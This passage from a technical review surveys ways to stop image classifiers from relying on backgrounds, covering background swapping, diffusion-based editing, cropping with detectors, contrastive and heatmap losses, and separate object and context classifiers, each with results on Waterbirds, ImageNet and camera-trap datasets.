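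The method uses two masks per image because the cut-out should include as little of the lake as possible, while the background should contain nothing of the bird. As an invented example, suppose the cut-out takes only squares whose probability of showing the bird is above 0.7, and the program clears every square above 0.3 from the background. A doubtful square at the bird's edge, with a probability of 0.5, then ends up in neither part. Roder and Schweighofer set the two thresholds by looking at sample results, but an automatic rule based on the labelled images worked just as well.

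An existing network for repairing images then fills the holes. Before pasting, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each bird at random, which improved the results further. The classifier trains with the ordinary loss and needs no masks once it is in use. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% with the minority images in the training set. Without them it was 92.2%, compared with 33.4% for standard training.

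The algorithm in its ideal form draws land and water equally often, so someone would have to label every background. Roder and Schweighofer avoid this by choosing one of the two classes at random and taking a background from an image of that class. In Waterbirds, 95% of landbirds are on land and 5% of waterbirds are, so this also gives land about half the time. They compared three ways of drawing the background:

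| How the program draws a background | Worst group, with minority images | Worst group, without |
|---|---|---|
| Land or water equally often, from background labels | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| Either class equally often, then a background from that class | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Any background from the whole set | 93.1% | 91.7% |

The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so background labels are hardly worth the trouble here.

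A general-purpose segmentation network, which outlines any object named in a text prompt, could replace the detector. Roder and Schweighofer point out that such networks are much larger (about 30 times in their case) and may do poorly on industrial or scientific images unlike their training data.

### Which mistakes in cutting and filling matter

To find out how careful the labelling has to be, Roder and Schweighofer used the true outlines in Waterbirds to simulate three kinds of annotator. A generous annotator marks any square that contains at least one pixel of the bird, a strict one marks only squares the bird covers completely, and a moderate one, included for comparison, marks squares that are at least a quarter bird. Generous labels lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, but strict labels lowered it a great deal.

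Coarse grids of 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 squares also reduced worst-group accuracy substantially, regardless of how many images had labels. Grids finer than 16 × 16 improved it modestly, provided enough images had labels.

The method of filling the hole mattered much less. The repair network worked best, but filling the hole with the background's average colour, or with scrambled pixels or patches from the background, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points and average accuracy by 1 point. Fixed grey and random noise worked worst.

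The independent draw suggests why a leftover piece of the bird does more harm than a badly filled hole. Both appear behind waterbirds and landbirds equally often, so the network learns to ignore them. Ignoring a smear of average colour does no harm, but the network needs features such as wings to recognise birds. If a duck's tail and feet remain in the lake when a woodpecker is placed in front of it, training on the label "landbird" teaches the network to disregard features of ducks. A repair network can make this worse, because it may paint part of the duck back in based on the remaining feet.

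A mask that is too large has the opposite fault of including a rim of lake around the duck, and this rim still predicts the label. It is more surprising that the rim did little harm. Perhaps it is harder for a network to distinguish the rim from the rest of the scene than to recognise the bird.

Better masks may still help. Roder and Schweighofer also made a dataset of generated vehicle pictures in which each type of vehicle appears in two settings during training and two others in the test. Worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with detailed masks and 87.2% with the detector's masks, although results varied by about 2 points between runs.

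### Recombining all of ImageNet

ImageNet has over a million photographs, too many for anyone to inspect the masks, so Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of mask when they applied background swapping to it in *ForAug*. They prompted a segmentation network with the class and a broader category, such as "a sorrel, a type of horse", because the network may not have learned the rarer word. They used still broader categories to obtain up to three masks per image. For each mask, an object-removal network filled the hole left by the object.

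Six classifiers trained on ImageNet then helped to choose among the candidates. Let $p_o$ be the average probability that they give the correct class when they see only the object on grey, and $p_b$ the same for the filled background. Let $r$ be the size of the object relative to the background image. The program keeps the mask with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \log p_o + \log(1 - p_b) + 2\log\bigl(1 - |r - 0.1|\bigr)$$

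The score penalises masks that are too tight. Suppose a mask leaves a horse's legs in the background, so that $p_o$ is 0.8, $p_b$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.1. Its score is −0.92. A more generous mask with $p_o$ at 0.9, $p_b$ at 0.1 and $r$ at 0.2 scores higher, at −0.42. A weakness of the score is that the six classifiers may themselves depend on backgrounds. They could give a stable a high probability for "horse" even if no part of the horse is left.

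The program also discards backgrounds that are at least 80% filling, about a tenth of the total. Preparing all the data took just under 30 hours on one machine with several processors, roughly twice as long as training one mid-sized network, and developers can reuse the result. During training, every object appears once per pass, at a random position and in a new size, on a background from any class. In a test on a smaller dataset, choosing backgrounds from any class gave higher accuracy than using only those from the object's own class, even though many of the pairings are implausible.

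Nauen and colleagues started with plain copying and pasting and built up to the full method, measuring a small vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs at each stage. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Objects pasted onto other, complete training photographs | 31.6% |
| Objects also vary in size | 43.0% |
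| Backgrounds have their own object removed and the hole filled | 68.7% |
| Unedited photographs mixed in | 81.2% |
| Softer edges, and no backgrounds that are mostly filling | 81.4% |

The same network reached 79.1% without any pasting, so most of these versions lowered accuracy. Removing the old object from the background added 25.7 points. Filling had only a small effect on Waterbirds because even the crudest method had removed most of the bird, whereas the plain copies here keep a whole second object that the label doesn't name.

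When the network trained only on edited images, accuracy was still 10.4 points lower than with no pasting, a loss similar to that in ImageNet-9. Adding unedited photographs more than made up for this loss. Their share rises during training, so the network trains mostly on edited images early on and on more unedited ones towards the end. Softening the edges of the cut-outs raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

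Nauen and colleagues also shrank and enlarged the masks before pasting, this time on the smaller dataset. Larger masks barely changed the accuracy, while smaller ones quickly lowered it, as in Waterbirds. They attribute the drop to cut-outs that no longer show the whole object. Strict labels in Waterbirds would also cut off parts of the bird, and they would leave parts of it in the background as well. The experiments don't show which of these two faults lowers accuracy more.

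The benefit of the complete method depended on the network and on how much other augmentation was used. A mid-sized vision transformer with only basic augmentation gained 6.0 points on ImageNet, from 69.5% to 75.5%. A ResNet-50 gained 0.5 points, and two smaller transformers already trained with heavy augmentation gained nothing. The loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds shrank for all the transformers, mainly because accuracy on those backgrounds rose. This was true on both ImageNet-9 and CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds.

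*ForAug* also moves and resizes objects, which accounts for some of the gain because it makes the classifier less reliant on the object being in the centre of the picture. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs lost 24.0% of its accuracy, on average, when the object moved away from the centre, compared with 16.4% after training on recombined images.

### Keeping the background and repainting the object

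A pasted bird keeps its original lighting and may float above the ground, whereas an image generator can produce a bird that fits the scene. Most of the work described here uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt.

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, reverse the usual swap. Their method, Diffusion Driven Balancing, keeps the background and replaces the object, so a landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest. It has five steps:

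1. Teach the generator a new word for each class. The program adjusts the word's numerical representation until prompts that contain it reproduce 20 to 40 sample images, preferably of the minority group.
2. From each class, choose the images on which a standard classifier has the lowest loss, because these are mostly majority images.
3. Let a segmentation network mark the bird, and let the generator repaint only the marked area, using the word for the other class.
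4. Discard edits that appear to have failed.
5. Retrain the classifier on the original images and the remaining edits, with extra weight on the edits.

Selecting images by loss worked well for landbirds. Only 8 of the 1,300 images selected showed a landbird on water. Selection made little difference for waterbirds, because balancing the groups required nearly all of them, including the 56 on land.

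Each edited image $x'$ has to pass two tests in step 4. The standard classifier must give the old class a lower probability than it gives that class on average for its training images. If the probability stays high, the generator has probably left the old bird more or less as it was. The classifier's score for the new class, $f_{\text{new}}$, must also rise because of the repainted area. To measure this, the program blends the original image $x$ gradually into the edited one and adds up the contribution of every pixel $k$ in the mask:

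$$\rho = \sum_{k \in \text{mask}} (x'_k - x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{\text{new}}\bigl(x + \alpha(x' - x)\bigr)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

The edited picture stays in the training set only if $\rho$ is above a threshold. This removes pictures in which the generator has painted something that confuses the classifier without looking like the new class.

The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50. The version of MetaShift here is harder than the one Park and colleagues used. Its training images show cats on beds and sofas and dogs near benches and bicycles, but shelves are the only background in its test images.

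| Dataset | Standard training | All edits | Edits after filtering | Edits discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 91.3% | 93.0% | 38% |
| MetaShift | 67.0% | 80.6% | 81.2% | 54% |

On Waterbirds, most of the improvement came without any filtering, although the filter flagged a large share of the images. Filtering mattered more on CelebA, where the generator repaints hair, and raised worst-group accuracy from 81.7% to 85.8%. On Waterbirds, filtering had a small effect compared with other settings. Worst-group accuracy there was 88.9% without the new words and ranged from 89.9% to 93.0% when they came from 10, 20, 30 or 40 images, with no steady trend. The 93.0% is from the best of these settings, so a developer starting afresh should expect somewhat less.

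On MetaShift, the filter removed three quarters of the images in which the generator was meant to turn a dog into a cat. In many of the original photographs, the dog was tiny or missing, so the generator had little or nothing to repaint. Like ordinary pasting, editing is therefore most reliable when the photograph shows one clearly visible object.

### Generating whole images of rare kinds

*SAGE* (Subpopulation-Aware Generative Enhancement), from September 2026, uses neither masks nor group labels. It starts from clusters of CLIP features, which tend to match the background. It assigns each cluster a new word and trains the generator further on the dataset, using prompts that combine the class with this word. The generator can then generate, for instance, a landbird together with whatever the pictures in one cluster have in common.

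The program generates as many images as the original training set contains and favours rare clusters. Cluster $G$, with $N(G)$ original images, gets the share

$$P(G) = \frac{1/N(G)}{\sum_{G'} 1/N(G')}$$

A cluster of 25 images therefore receives 20 times as many new images as one of 500. Two of the Waterbirds clusters with an unusual pairing of bird and background had 25 images each. Before calculating the shares, the program merges clusters whose words have become almost the same. Otherwise, a common scene split across many small clusters would count as rare in each of them.

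All the generated images go into the training set without individual checks. A further set, with the same number of images for each merged cluster, is used to retrain the classifier's last layer. The table shows the separate effect of each use on worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 73.2% | 64.2% |
| With added images from a plain prompt ("a photo of" and the class) | 70.5% | 65.6% |
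| With added images from rare clusters | 77.5% | 70.3% |
| Original images, last layer retrained on generated images | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| Added images from rare clusters and a retrained last layer | 89.5% | 79.1% |

The fourth row gives the best of three sizes for the retraining set, so it is slightly optimistic. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the thousands of additional training images contributed about one point. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a standard network usually has the features it needs to recognise the birds. Retraining on the generated set did almost as well as retraining on real validation images with equal groups, which gave 89.7%, so the main advantage of the generated set is that nobody has to label backgrounds. But on MetaShift, the additional training images contributed 5.7 points.

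A rare cluster may be unrelated to the background. It may contain birds in an unusual pose or in poor light, and the program can't distinguish such clusters from those with a rare background. It also has no cluster for a pairing that never occurs in the dataset, and so no word for generating that pairing. If the dataset contains no waterbirds on land, for example, a simple swap can still produce them, but this method can't.

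### Editing scenes with text prompts

A generator can also change the surroundings in response to a written instruction. In *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-based Augmentation*, Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) used language models to describe the settings in a dataset, such as places or weather, and then used a generator to edit each photograph to match these descriptions. They also filtered the results, using CLIP to remove obvious failures and a classifier trained on the original data to remove subtler ones. The classifier's filter rejects edits that it classifies with high confidence.

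*A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) repeats the original finding that the method beat all the alternatives on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera photographs. But Dunlap and colleagues later announced on their project's page that a bug had affected how they saved their trained networks, and that they were rerunning the experiments. In the new runs, ordinary augmentation beat their method on a dataset of bird species, and images generated from text alone beat it on aircraft with a ResNet-50. They mention no such reversal for iWildCam, but until corrected figures are available, the original result is weak evidence that such edits help at new camera locations.

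### Errors that editing and generation can introduce

Pasting leaves the object's pixels intact, so its label stays correct as long as the mask is reasonable. A generator that edits the whole picture can change the shape of a beak or the colour of the plumage, and even a small change may turn one species into another. With Diffusion Driven Balancing, whether the label is correct depends entirely on whether the generator paints a convincing waterbird or landbird. Wrong labels weigh heavily in training, because the Waterbirds experiment multiplied the average loss on the generated images by 6 for one class and by 10 for the other.

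Filters don't fully protect against this, since the classifier used to filter the images was trained on the biased data. If the generator produces a perfect duck in a forest, a classifier that relies mainly on the forest will label it a landbird with near certainty, and the first test of Yazdan Parast and colleagues will reject the image. The confidence filter of Dunlap and colleagues could reject it for the same reason. Yet the classifier could learn most from these images. The problem is less serious on Waterbirds, where the standard network recognises many birds on the wrong background. It should be worst in datasets with no exceptions, where the standard classifier relies most on the background.

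Generated images can also create a new spurious cue, because diffusion models may leave faint textures that a classifier can detect. If nearly all real images show the usual pairing and nearly all generated ones the unusual pairing, a network could predict the class that usually goes with the background in real images and the other class in generated ones. It would then classify most training images correctly without using the bird's features, but fail on real images with the unusual pairing. As *SAGE* notes, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by training first on balanced generated images and only then on real ones. Automated Background Swapping avoids it by pasting both classes in the same way onto both types of background.

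The generator may share the bias it is supposed to correct. Its training photographs also show most ducks on water, so a plain prompt for a waterbird will usually produce a lake too. This may be why images from the plain prompt lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 70.5%, although nobody counted how many of them contained lakes. Nauen and colleagues object to text-generated backgrounds for a similar reason and prefer to remove objects from real photographs, which leaves most of each scene unchanged.

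Pasted objects often end up in impossible places or at the wrong size. Roder and Schweighofer saw no harm to average accuracy but warn that this could cause unexpected failures where safety matters. Waterbirds and the swapped test images of ImageNet-9 are poor tests of this risk. The Waterbirds test images are also cut-out birds on unrelated backgrounds, and the swapped ImageNet-9 images came from the same procedure as the training images. The results on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on CounterAnimal are more reassuring because the objects in those images were not cut out and pasted.

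## Removing the background or directing the model to the object

A developer can avoid collecting photographs or creating new scenes by removing the background before classification, or by changing the training loss to reduce the benefit of using the background. Removing the background requires running an object detector every time someone uses the classifier. Changing the loss adds work only during training, but most versions need a mask or bounding box for each training image.

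### Detecting the object and classifying the crop

Wildlife-camera projects often use two networks in sequence. A detector such as MegaDetector, trained on many wildlife-camera photographs, draws a box around each animal without naming the species. The program then cuts out the box and enlarges it for a second network, which names the species. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) treats this as established best practice.

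Cropping images to the animal usually raises accuracy. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), cropping raised accuracy by 10.3%, 5.2% and 10% on three datasets. The smallest gain was on European animals, which MegaDetector had probably not seen in training. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) also found that crops worked significantly better than whole images, and suggests that removing background pixels lets the network focus on the animal.

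But a crop also shows the animal in more detail. If a fox spans a tenth of the frame and the classifier takes images 224 pixels wide, the fox is about 22 pixels wide when the whole photograph is used but can fill most of the width in a crop. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) tested three networks on whole frames at 224 and 896 pixels. The higher resolution helped two of them modestly, but all three did better with crops than with whole frames of either size. Extra detail may still explain part of the crops' advantage, since a chimpanzee that spans a tenth of the frame is about 90 pixels wide even at 896.

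Accuracy at new locations is better evidence of whether a classifier depends on the background. Beery and colleagues note that none of the earlier wildlife-camera studies they reviewed had tested this, though some used crops or outlines. In their own data, cropping removed only half of the loss of accuracy at new cameras. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* found that a classifier using crops was still around 15% less accurate at new locations.

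### What a crop still contains

A rectangular box around a heron includes the reeds between its legs and the water around its neck. A general-purpose segmentation network such as Segment Anything can remove this background by taking the detector's box as input and outlining the object inside it.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, measured how much masking the background adds to cropping. They used Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In training, 97% of each breed's pictures had the same type of background, and the test pictures had a different one. A ResNet-50 reached 71.4% accuracy on whole pictures, 95.0% on pictures cropped to the dog, and 95.6% when the remaining background was also masked. Cropping therefore provided nearly all of the benefit, at least for dogs that a detector can find easily.

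A mask can't remove the effects of the surroundings on the animal's appearance, such as a green tint from nearby leaves or the glare of a camera's flash. It can also cut off a tail or a beak. The classifier should be trained on crops or masks from the same program that will produce them when the classifier is in use, because an animal on a plain black background looks unlike an ordinary photograph.

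### Running costs and missed objects

Roder and Schweighofer chose background swapping over this approach because a classifier that sees only the object needs reliable masks both in training and in use, and the detector adds computation for every image. The extra computation can be manageable. Beery and colleagues ran the detector in their 2019 pipeline on 4.8 million photographs from Idaho. It took under three days on 16 graphics processors, or less than a second of processor time per photograph. About 80% of the photographs had no confident detection, so people did not have to review them.

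A system that classifies crops needs a rule for photographs in which the detector finds nothing. *Bag of Tricks for Long-Tail Visual Recognition of Animal Species* (2022) crops the image only if the detector's confidence is above 0.6, and otherwise classifies the whole photograph. In 2018, Beery and colleagues measured accuracies at new cameras of about 80% for crops and 59% for whole photographs. At those rates, if a detector missed 10% of animals, discarding the missed animals would leave 72% of all animals correctly classified, while using whole photographs for them would give 78%.

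The real figure could be lower because detectors don't miss animals at random. If the detector tends to miss animals in unusual surroundings, the program uses the whole photograph in the cases where the background is most misleading. In the Idaho project, the detector worked well in snow even though its wildlife-camera training photographs contained none. This is encouraging, but Beery and colleagues give no figures for it.

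A detector can also be right to find no animal in a labelled photograph. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, the detector rejected many photographs that had a species label. Most came from bursts in which every frame had the same label, although the animal appeared in only one or two. Training on the empty frames would teach a classifier to predict the species from the scene, so removing them is useful even if the final classifier uses whole photographs.

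### A loss for pictures without the object

A developer who wants to avoid a detector in use can show the network edited pictures during training. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, make two edited versions of each image. One keeps the object and replaces the background, and the other removes the object and fills the hole. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the loss is

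$$-\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \log P(y \mid x_{\text{new background}}) \;-\; \log\bigl(1 - P(y \mid x_{\text{no object}})\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is small when the network still predicts "waterbird" for a duck after the lake behind it has been replaced, and the third is small when the network does not predict "waterbird" from the lake alone. For example, the third term is 2.3 if the network gives an empty lake a 90% probability of "waterbird", and 0.1 if it gives 10%.

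With two classes, the third term has a side effect, because "not a waterbird" can only mean "landbird". In Waterbirds, 1,057 of the water scenes with the bird removed come from waterbird images and 184 from landbird images. If the network can't distinguish the two groups, the third term is lowest when the network gives these scenes a 15% probability of "waterbird". The network may then treat water as evidence for a landbird, reversing the original cue. It might avoid this by learning that the rule applies only when no bird is in the picture.

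Training the model to give all classes equal probability on an empty scene would not reverse the background cue, but Chang and colleagues found that this worked poorly. In their own tests on Waterbirds, removing the bird and filling the gap with the best method raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds and slightly lowered it on the usual ones.

How the removed region is filled matters more here than in background swapping. Chang and colleagues got their best results on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds when a neural network painted in the missing region. On Waterbirds, filling it with noise or shuffled pixels gave lower accuracy on unusual backgrounds than standard training. An unnatural patch may let the network satisfy the third term by recognising the patch, without changing how it uses a real lake. On ImageNet-9, Chang and colleagues removed the whole bounding box to hide the object's silhouette.

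### Contrastive training

The loss of Chang and colleagues acts on the network's predictions, while contrastive training acts on the features behind them. Wang, Machiraju and colleagues (2022), in *CLAD*, compare each training image with two kinds of edited image. A positive example shows the same object on a background from another class, and a negative example shows a different class of object on a background typical of the original image's class. For a duck on a lake, the positive could be the same duck in a forest and a negative could be a woodpecker on a lake. The contrastive loss is

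$$L_{\text{con}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\frac{s_i^- - s^+}{\tau}\Bigr)$$

Here $s^+$ is the similarity between the features of the original image and those of its positive, on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity to the $i$-th of the $N$ negatives is $s_i^-$, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.2. Suppose the original image is the duck on the lake, its positive is the duck in the forest, and its only negative is the woodpecker on a lake. If the similarity is 0.9 to the negative and 0.5 to the positive, the loss is 2.1. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is 0.1. Training therefore makes features more similar for images of the same object and less similar for images that share only a background.

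Because making 32 negatives for every image would be slow, the program stores the features of recent positives in a separate queue for each class of background and reuses them as negatives. For example, a landbird that it has pasted onto a lake can later serve as a negative for any waterbird.

CLAD adds the contrastive loss to the ordinary loss on the original photographs. A variant, CLAD+, also applies the ordinary loss to the positives. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9:

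| Training | Photographs | Random swap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 96.0% | 73.4% | 14.1 |
| Randomly swapped backgrounds | 88.4% | 86.7% | 0.4 |
| CLAD | 95.9% | 87.5% | 2.6 |
| CLAD+ | 95.6% | 89.3% | 1.2 |

Wang and colleagues report that CLAD+ scores 4.1 points higher on random backgrounds than the best earlier method they list, which reaches 85.2%. Its gain over plain training on swapped backgrounds is only 2.6 points. The clearer advantage is that accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly falls. Some of this probably comes from including the original photographs in training, as it did for *ForAug*, so the table doesn't show how much the contrastive loss contributes to CLAD+. Choosing negatives with matching backgrounds contributed little to CLAD+, which still reached 89.1% with negatives on backgrounds from random classes, although CLAD fell from 87.5%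 to 85.3%.

CLAD+ also made the network's predictions more stable. Swapping the original background for a random one changed the prediction for 3.1% of images, compared with 20.0% after ordinary training. But the training positives were made much like the test images, by cutting out objects with GrabCut. Chang and colleagues left background swaps out of their own ImageNet-9 comparison because they considered this similarity an unfair advantage. When Wang and colleagues used a different segmentation method in training, CLAD+ still reached 88.3%, so adaptation to GrabCut's rough edges can't explain most of the gain.

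### Penalties on heatmaps

A heatmap penalty needs masks but no edited images. During training, the program calculates how strongly the score $f_y$ for the correct class responds to each pixel, and adds a penalty for responses outside the object. Chang and colleagues tested a version called GradMask, from earlier work by other researchers:

$$L_{\text{map}} = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_k (1 - m_k)\left(\dfrac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_k}\right)^2}{\sum_k (1 - m_k)}$$

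The mask $m_k$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the fraction is the average squared response over the background pixels. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On Waterbirds, a moderate penalty raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 76.1% to 77.6%. A penalty 100 times stronger lowered it to 72.4%, although the heatmaps then located the bird better, scoring 57.7 out of 100 compared with 48.8 after standard training. Chang and colleagues also cite a study of two large medical datasets in which controlling the heatmaps did little to improve accuracy on new data.

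One likely reason is that the penalty applies to tiny changes in pixels. A network's answer can stay the same when a lake gets slightly brighter but still change when a forest replaces the lake. Heatmaps can also be misleading, so a cleaner map after such training is weak evidence that the network has stopped using the background.

### Separating an object from its usual companions

Masks are unnecessary if the labels name both the object and the thing that usually appears with it. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context*, used COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels surfaces such as grass. Its training images show skis with a person 2,209 times and without one only 29 times. To find such pairs automatically, they trained a standard classifier and calculated

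$$\text{bias}(b, c) = \frac{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ and } c}{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ but not } c}$$

If the classifier gives skis an average probability of 0.8 with a person in the picture and 0.2 without, the ratio is 4. The researchers kept the 20 pairs with the highest ratios among those that appear together often enough.

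Their first remedy penalises overlap between the heatmaps for the two labels, so the network can't recognise skis from the skier's body. On its own, this penalty could push the maps onto irrelevant parts of the picture, so a second term keeps them close to the standard classifier's.

The more successful remedy splits the features before the final layer into two random halves, $x_o$ and $x_s$, each with its own weights:

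$$\text{scores} = W_o^{\top} x_o + W_s^{\top} x_s$$

When a training image shows skis with a person, the network uses and updates both halves. When it shows skis alone, the network replaces $x_s$ with its recent average and does not update $W_s$. This forces $x_o$ to recognise the skis alone, while $x_s$ can specialise in context. Images without the companion also get extra weight, equal to the square root of the ratio of images with the companion to images without it, which is about 8.7 for skis. The trained network uses both halves, so it runs at the same speed as before.

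The table gives the results for the 20 pairs. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 if the classifier ranks every image that contains the object above every image that doesn't.

| Training | Object without its companion | Object with its companion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Images with the companion removed from training | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Ten times the weight on images without the companion | 30.4 | 60.8 |
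| Less overlap between heatmaps | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Extra weight alone helped most when the companion was absent, but it lowered the score by 5.4 points when the companion was present. Splitting the features avoided nearly all of that loss. Some results differed greatly from the average. Skis without a person, for example, gained 24.2 points. Scores for objects without their companions all remain low, partly because these images often have other difficulties, such as small objects or poor light.

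For Waterbirds, the companion would be the land or water background, so a developer would need background labels. The split also depends on images that break the usual pairing. If no landbird appears on water, $x_o$ is never trained to recognise one without its usual context.

### Keeping context for blurred and hidden objects

Singh and colleagues kept context in the network because it is useful when the object is hard to see. *Context in object detection* (2025) makes the same point about people, who can use the surroundings to infer what a partly hidden object is. A classifier given only a crop cannot use the surroundings in this way.

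Ying and colleagues had found a trade-off between performance on new backgrounds and performance on corrupted objects. They tried to reduce it by training on the original images and two kinds of edited image. Objects placed on random backgrounds keep their class label, as in background swapping. Images with the object blacked out are labelled by background type, such as "lake". Chang and colleagues also train on images with the object removed, but only to stop the network from predicting the object's class. Ying and colleagues' scene labels also encourage the network to represent object and background separately, and the weights on the three losses control the balance.

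On natural backgrounds, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 36.8% for clear objects in mismatched scenes and from 71.9% to 73.9% for corrupted objects in their usual scenes. On coloured backgrounds, accuracy rose from 29.1% to 43.0% for the clear objects but fell from 95.2% to 92.0% for the corrupted ones, so the method did not remove the trade-off. Results were similar when Segment Anything supplied the masks.

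### Separate classifiers for object and context

Janouskova and colleagues keep the two sources of evidence apart by training one classifier on crops and another on whole images. A detector that takes text prompts finds the object, using a general word such as "dog" or "mushroom". If it finds nothing, or its confidence is too low, the program uses the whole-image classifier alone. Otherwise it combines the two answers by one of several rules:

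- **More confident answer:** take the prediction with the higher probability.
- **Learned weights:** add the two classifiers' scores, with a separate weight for each classifier and class.
- **Object first:** accept the object classifier's answer if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise take the more confident answer.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. For a duck in a forest, the object classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 75%, while the whole-image classifier gives "landbird" 95%. The object-first rule outputs "waterbird", but the more-confident rule outputs "landbird". If the duck is on a lake and so blurred that the object classifier gives "landbird" only 55%, a whole-image classifier that gives "waterbird" 90% can correct the error.

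The table compares these rules on 120 dog breeds, on fungi and on a harder version of Spawrious, where every training picture of a breed has the same type of background. The fungi figures are averages over species.

| Classifier | Dog breeds | Fungi | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.3% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Object only | 91.3% | 43.1% | 91.3% |
| Both, more confident answer | 91.7% | 45.2% | 76.7% |
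| Both, learned weights | 92.1% | 48.3% | 77.0% |
| Both, object first | 91.7% | 44.7% | 91.3% |

Learned weights work best when the test images resemble the training images, while the object-first rule is safest when backgrounds change. A developer can't rely on ordinary validation images to choose between them. On Spawrious, the rule that did best in validation scored 43.0% on the test images, no better than the whole-image classifier, because the validation images had the same backgrounds as the training images.

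The gain on fungi may have little to do with context. Combining any two networks tends to raise accuracy, and combining two whole-image classifiers gave 48.5%, slightly more than the best combination of an object classifier and a whole-image classifier. On dog breeds, two whole-image classifiers reached 91.1%, compared with 92.2% for an object classifier and a whole-image classifier, so separating the inputs seemed to help a little.

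Another result for fungi can't be correct as published. Janouskova and colleagues report that the more-confident rule raised the accuracy of BioCLIP, a pretrained network for recognising species, from 18.6% on whole images to 37.8%. BioCLIP's accuracy on crops was 16.9%. The rule picks either the whole-image answer or the crop answer, so its accuracy can't exceed the sum of the two accuracies, 35.5%. The figures were probably not all calculated in the same way.

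The method is also harder to use when a picture contains many kinds of object. For ImageNet, the researchers prompted the detector with the correct label, which is unavailable in real use. On photographs from 15 ImageNet classes in unusual settings, the object classifier reached 85.9% with these prompts. When the prompts came from the whole-image classifier's guesses, it reached 81.2%, about the same as the whole-image classifier alone (81.3%).

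Newer segmentation networks are still better at finding an object than at identifying it. Roder and Schweighofer used SAM 3, a 2025 successor to Segment Anything, directly as a classifier on Waterbirds, and it scored 38.0% on the worst group, so a developer would still need a separate classifier for the crops.

Using two classifiers roughly doubles the computation needed for training and use, and the detector adds more. Janouskova and colleagues suggest running the whole-image classifier only when the object classifier's confidence is low. Context can also come from a written record instead of the picture. When Janouskova and colleagues adjusted the object classifier's probabilities for the recorded habitat of each fungus, its accuracy rose from 44.0% to 48.2%.

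Separate outputs also show a user whether a prediction comes from the object or the background. In one fungus photograph, the whole-image and background classifiers were confident and correct, probably because they recognised a hand and a viewpoint from a training image taken in another year. Janouskova and colleagues advise against eating a mushroom if the object classifier has low confidence, even if the other two have high confidence.

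## How many backgrounds are needed, and which background information to keep

Pasting animals onto random backgrounds makes a network rely less on the scene, but also removes information that would help at a new location. If zebras appear as often in rainforest as on savanna, the network can no longer use the habitat to identify a blurred zebra. A developer could instead leave the photographs unedited and train on so many locations that accidental links between scene and species disappear. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) used a simplified model to calculate how well each approach works with a given number of locations. They then tested a compromise that changes the scene but keeps the habitat.

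### Useful and spurious parts of a background

Gao and colleagues divide the information in a photograph into four kinds:

| Kind of feature | Example | Differs between locations? | Predicts the species at new locations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The animal's shape and markings | No | Yes |
| Noise | The direction the animal faces | No | No |
| Useful background | Savanna or forest | Yes | Yes |
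| Spurious background | Two trees in front of the camera | Yes | No |

Habitat is useful because it is related to species wherever the camera is placed. For example, wild elephants live on the Kenyan savanna but not in the forests of Guatemala. The number of trees is unrelated to species across all possible locations, but the two can be correlated in the few locations that a training set contains.

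### Why more photographs per location don't help

Suppose a team has one camera on the savanna, facing two trees, and one in a forest, facing three. In every photograph from these cameras, the number of trees identifies the habitat, so it also helps predict the animal. A million more photographs from the same cameras would not change this, because they would show the same trees. If the team added a third camera on the savanna, facing three trees, the number of trees would no longer always identify the habitat.

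The number of locations determines how many of these accidental matches occur. Suppose a scene has 500 details, each equally likely to be present or absent at any location. With five locations, about 31 of the details would match the habitat perfectly, or be its exact opposite, by chance. With ten locations, about one would. With 20, there would almost certainly be none, although combinations of details could still predict the habitat. Taking more photographs at each location doesn't change these numbers.

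Real datasets can have many photographs but few locations. *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* used 47,279 photographs from 36 locations, or about 1,300 per location. Its best accuracy was 95.6% at familiar locations and 68.7% at new ones, as Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues report in *Copy-paste augmentation improves automatic species identification in camera trap images*.

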